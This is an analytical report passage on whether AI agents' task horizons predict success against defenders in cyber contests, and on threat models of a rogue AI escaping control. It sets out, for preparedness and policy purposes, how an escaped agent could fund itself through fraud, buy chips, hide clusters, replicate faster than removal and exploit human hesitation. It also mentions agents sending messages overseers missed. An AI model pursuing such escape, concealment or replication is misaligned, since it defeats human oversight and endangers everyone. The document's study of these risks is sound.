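The direct test would compare models' rankings in contests against opponents with their task horizons and their scores on a general index. CyberArena is the best source of contest rankings, but reliable horizons are apparently missing for its top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. This is partly because the tournament took place when METR's suite had too few hard tasks for the models strong enough to lead it.

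General indices avoid that problem, but they usually rate a model alone, whereas CyberArena rates a model together with the software that runs it. METR also used its own agent software, while CyberArena's entrants used products such as Codex and Claude Code. The rankings could therefore differ because of the software, even if facing opponents made no difference.

Even with complete data, 12 entrants would be too few to estimate precisely how well horizon predicts contest score. If the observed correlation were 0.6, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.04 to 0.87, so horizon could be a nearly useless predictor or a very good one. If horizons were available for only three entrants, the rankings by horizon and by score would match perfectly by chance one time in six.

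The correlation will also look weaker in a tournament of recent models than it would across all models, because recent models' horizons vary less. GPT-2, with its two-second horizon, would certainly lose to GPT-5.6 Sol, but a tournament of recent models leaves out such pairings. For example, if the correlation were 0.9 across all models released since 2019, and the entrants' horizons were a third as spread out on a logarithmic scale, the expected correlation among the entrants would be about 0.57. Horizon could therefore be a good guide to progress over several years even if a tournament found a weak correlation.

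CyberArena's test without defenders is a small substitute for the missing task horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 had all solved the same 30 challenges, so those results could not have predicted Sol's clear lead once opponents defended the challenges, or how many successes each model would lose. A harder set might have separated the three. GLM-5.3 also finished above Opus 4.8 overall, with 68.5 points against about 65, despite capturing slightly fewer flags on these challenges, because the contest score includes defence and keeping the service running. The ranking to be predicted therefore depends on which abilities count towards the score.

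Other cases give modest support to the idea that task horizon predicts how models rank against opponents. Opus 5 outscored its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in CyberArena when both used the same software. Opus 4.6 defended better than the much smaller alias2-mini against the imitated hacking groups, and larger models tended to score higher in Diplomacy. None of these cases tests whether the models would rank in the same order against people.

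The Alias Robotics experiments give the clearest evidence that task horizon doesn't predict an agent's level of performance against opponents. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run, yet it took anywhere from none to most of its targets. Its horizon was the same each time, so horizon can't explain the differences, which came from the network, the defender and chance.

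## What organised human opposition to an uncontrolled AI would involve

So far, AI agents have mostly faced defenders from one organisation at a time, usually for no more than a few days. If an agent escaped its overseers and people recognised the danger, many organisations might act against it for months, with legal powers and physical access to machines. No contest or intrusion has tested an agent against this kind of opposition, so arguments about who would win depend on assumptions about money, computing power and concealment.

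| Opponent | What it could do that a defender in a contest cannot |
|---|---|
| The model's developer | Switch off copies on its own machines and study a saved copy for weaknesses |
| Cloud providers and online platforms | Close accounts and shut down rented machines |
| Banks and payment companies | Block or trace the money that pays for the machines |
| Police and courts | Demand records, seize equipment and arrest human helpers |
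| Intelligence agencies and governments | Trace activity across borders, cut power and coordinate everyone else |

Contests leave out nearly all of this, so they probably understate what people could do. But everyone in a contest agrees from the first minute that there is an attack and knows whose job it is to stop it, and people opposing a real uncontrolled AI may not have that advantage.

### The argument that agents could outgrow their opponents

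In 2023 METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, evade shutdown and cope with new problems. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024), in METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, consider agents that have this ability and that no person or organisation controls. Their argument, which Longterm Wiki summarises and partly reproduces, has four steps:

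1. Even fairly weak agents could earn large sums illegally. A 5% share of one common type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions a year.
2. They could use the money to get AI chips, even without legal standing.
3. With the skills of a cybersecurity expert, they could run those chips in hidden clusters that the authorities would probably find impractical to locate and shut down.
4. Nothing decisive therefore stops them from multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people.

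METR's researchers treat more than 10,000 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, as a dangerous scale. Running 10,000 of them for a year would cost about $175 million, assuming $2 an hour per chip. The researchers disagree about whether agents with only the minimum abilities would ever reach that scale.

Even if there is "no decisive barrier", most attempts could still fail. If agents had to overcome five separate obstacles and had a 70% chance with each, only 17% of attempts would get past all five. However, the post is two years old, and the step about hidden clusters looks more plausible now that AI models have broken into AISI's hardened range. But hiding from the police for months is a very different task from breaking into a network in a day or two.

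Holden Karnofsky makes a larger claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AI systems no more capable than people could kill, enslave or confine everyone if they coordinated to do so, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for each copy. The number of copies that could run for a year is then

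10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million,

where 3.15 × 10^7 is the number of seconds in a year. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be 32 million, more than ten times the personnel of the US armed forces.

These copies could earn money, buy more hardware and run more copies on it. To be safe from shutdown, they would need property that people didn't control. They might get it through human allies, or by secretly using a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether agents could already start small "rogue deployments" of this kind, and traces the motive to training that rewards them for solving problems by any means they find.

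An escaped agent would start with far fewer copies than Karnofsky's 320 million, which run on the developer's own computers. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so on his assumptions 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 copies, some 3,000 times fewer. Karnofsky expects people to deploy most copies for profit, so in his main scenario AI systems already at work throughout the economy turn on people together. He also considers a world with few AI systems but plenty of computing power that an escaped one could take over, which he describes in Carl Shulman's phrase as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

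Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would want to defeat humanity and assumes that they would coordinate to do it. In the worst version of this scenario, the AI systems that people would ask for help are also working against them. If those systems stayed loyal, large numbers of copies could help the human side instead. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, but nearly all were copies of one model.

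### Replication against removal

Both arguments depend on whether agents can spread to new machines faster than people can remove them. Suppose that agents occupy separate sites, each of which sets up new sites at rate g, and that people find and close each site at rate r. Let q be the chance that people eventually eliminate every site, starting from one. The first thing that happens is either that people close the site, with probability r/(g + r), or that it sets up a second one, and then people have to eliminate both. So

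q = r/(g + r) + [g/(g + r)] · q².

If people close sites at least as fast as agents set them up, they will eventually eliminate every site. If agents set up sites faster, the chance that people eventually eliminate them all is r/g starting from one site and (r/g)^n starting from n sites, where r is the rate at which people close sites and g is the rate at which agents set them up.

For example, suppose that each site takes 30 days on average to set up another, and people take 60 days on average to close one. People then have a 50% chance of eliminating the agents if the agents start with one site, but only a 3% chance if they start with five. The expected number of sites would grow a thousandfold in about 14 months. If people could close a site in 20 days on average, they would eventually eliminate the agents, however many sites the agents started with.

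Money and chips determine g in this model, and concealment determines r. The claim that authorities couldn't practically shut down hidden clusters implies that r would be close to zero. No contest or cyber range has measured either rate. The model also assumes that sites are independent, although seizing one might lead investigators to others. Closing an average of two sites per discovery would be just enough to stop the growth in the example.

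### Advantages on the human side

People start with nearly all of the hardware, electricity and money, and a rogue agent has to get what it needs from them. Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for AI systems, but he thinks a large population of such systems would probably find some way to protect itself. Whether people can contain AI systems may depend on timing. In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

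People can also learn between encounters. Chatham House (2026) gives examples of institutions that changed after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms, the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led governments to strengthen national cyber authorities. However, those changes came after serious harm, and the people making them were not fighting an opponent that was still growing.

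What defenders learn from one encounter also helps only if the next one is similar. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that ordinary self-spreading malware behaves the same way on every machine, so one fix can stop all of it, whereas agents that adapt at each step may need separate responses. This is a real concern, but copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, which the developer could look for in a saved copy.

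AI systems could help the people opposing an agent, as they already do in sorting security alerts. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, argues that defensive AI could use whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to scavenge computing power from machines whose owners were defending them. People would need to locate the rogue AI before they could use this advantage. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that an attack may be spread over several models and companies, so that the activity on any one model, or at any one company, is too limited to reveal it. They propose a global exchange through which AI developers and cloud providers would share information and coordinate their responses.

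### Last resorts

Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe.

| Option | Intended effect | Main costs | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics | Destroy or disable the machines the AI runs on | Widespread damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield much of the equipment, and the AI might recover better than people |
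| A global internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Disruption to finance, public safety, infrastructure and the human response itself | Much of the internet is outside US control, and the AI might find other routes |
| AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down | Deny it resources or remove it | The tools might cause harm or escape control themselves | The technology is speculative, and the rogue AI might defeat it |

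Using electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions to disable an AI's hardware would be an extreme measure. One explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for the start of a war. People would also lose much of the equipment they needed to deal with any AI systems that survived.

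An internet shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. One form of shutdown would disable the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Vermeer doubts that this would stop a capable AI, because the system exists mainly for people's convenience.

He considers AI tools more likely to work, but a tool that people restrict tightly enough to control might be too weak to defeat an unrestricted opponent. Plentiful computing power might make up for the restrictions, though nobody has tested this.

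Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. His conclusion applies to a late stage, when the AI has already spread. He left out cutting power to particular data centres, isolating parts of networks and all non-technical measures. He thinks more targeted action would probably be better where people can identify the targets. The paper therefore gives little reason to think organised opposition would fail if it began early.

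### Preparations and rehearsals

Opposition may well start late, because few organisations seem to have prepared for it. Gruetzemacher (2026), a reviewer of Vermeer's paper, notes that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and that developers rehearse their procedures.

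The Future Society's report on its 2025 Athens Roundtable (2026) concludes that people detect AI incidents too late and that response capacity "exists on paper only". According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

Governments have begun to rehearse the decisions they would face. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later. The participants treated attribution as a key need because it shaped how other countries would respond. The week's delay was realistic, since it took nine days to attribute the Hugging Face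 intrusion. If the number of agents doubled every two days, there would be about 11 times as many after a week.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who should decide what, but not whether the decisions would work, because no AI agent is there to resist them.

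### If nobody resists

This report began with the argument that an AI would have to overcome people who resist it in order to escape human control. One objection is that people may never openly resist. They might not notice what was happening, might disagree about it, or might depend too much on the system to switch it off.

Several parts of Karnofsky's account support the objection. The AI systems he describes behave well most of the time, and even after they acquire their own property, it could remain unclear how large a threat they pose. People might also hesitate to attack AI systems that had powerful weapons or human allies. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a cruder possibility, in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population and frightens everyone else into submission.

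If the objection is right, loss of control does not always require an agent that can compete with human opponents. An agent that did badly in every contest could still end up beyond control if people left it alone for long enough, so poor results against defenders would be less reassuring than they look.

One reply is that staying hidden from investigators already takes skill against opponents. People who search records, follow payments and compare notes are adapting to the agent even if they never find it. Task horizons don't measure how well an agent can evade investigators, and known intrusions are a poor guide because stealthy ones tend to go undetected.

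The reply works only when somebody is looking. OpenAI's staff saw some of its agents' messages in May 2026 but didn't understand their significance, so the agents didn't need to hide well. Disagreement among people can also help an agent, even if the agent did nothing to cause it. Two governments might each suspect the other of an attack, or a company might dispute a regulator's warning. Causing such disagreement through deception would also be a skill, but contests between hacking programs wouldn't test it.

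Organised opposition is hardest to rely on when people depend on the AI. People are reluctant to switch off a system that does valuable work, and an agent with a long task horizon can probably do more of that work. A long horizon could therefore contribute to loss of control by making the agent useful, even if the agent never has to defeat human opponents.

A system that people could stop but choose not to is not yet out of control in the strict sense. But they may delay until it has enough copies, money or allies to survive an attempt to stop it. The premise about resistance is therefore too strong. An agent must be able to defeat the opposition it meets or grow strong enough before any forms. The longer people wait, the less skill against opponents it will need.

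### Definitions and thresholds

Official documents increasingly mention loss of control but give little guidance on how well an agent would have to perform against people trying to stop it. According to Gruetzemacher, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment written for governments, defines loss of control in terms of AI systems operating outside anyone's control. This definition describes an outcome without setting a level of ability. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term also appears in California's Senate Bill 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some developers' safety policies, but that there is no shared understanding of what it means in practice.

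Autonomous replication has had a more definite place in safety policy. According to METR's 2024 post, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, 27 nations at that year's AI Seoul Summit included it in their agreement on thresholds for severe risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also included evaluations of it in their safety frameworks. But METR then gave lower priority to a specific threshold for rogue replication and preferred to evaluate general autonomy and the ability to adapt, according to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. That is a sensible way to get early warning, but it doesn't test how an AI would fare against people trying to stop it.

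None of these accounts mentions a threshold for success against active human opposition. Developers revise their frameworks often, so a newer version could contain one.

A scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to describing a failed human response. Level five, the highest, covers cases where corrective measures no longer work and people have few ways to contain the harm. However, the scale rates warning signs from research and incidents, not how well an agent does in tests against defenders. One level-four sign is evidence of strategic concealment, and an agent that hid successfully would leave no such evidence.
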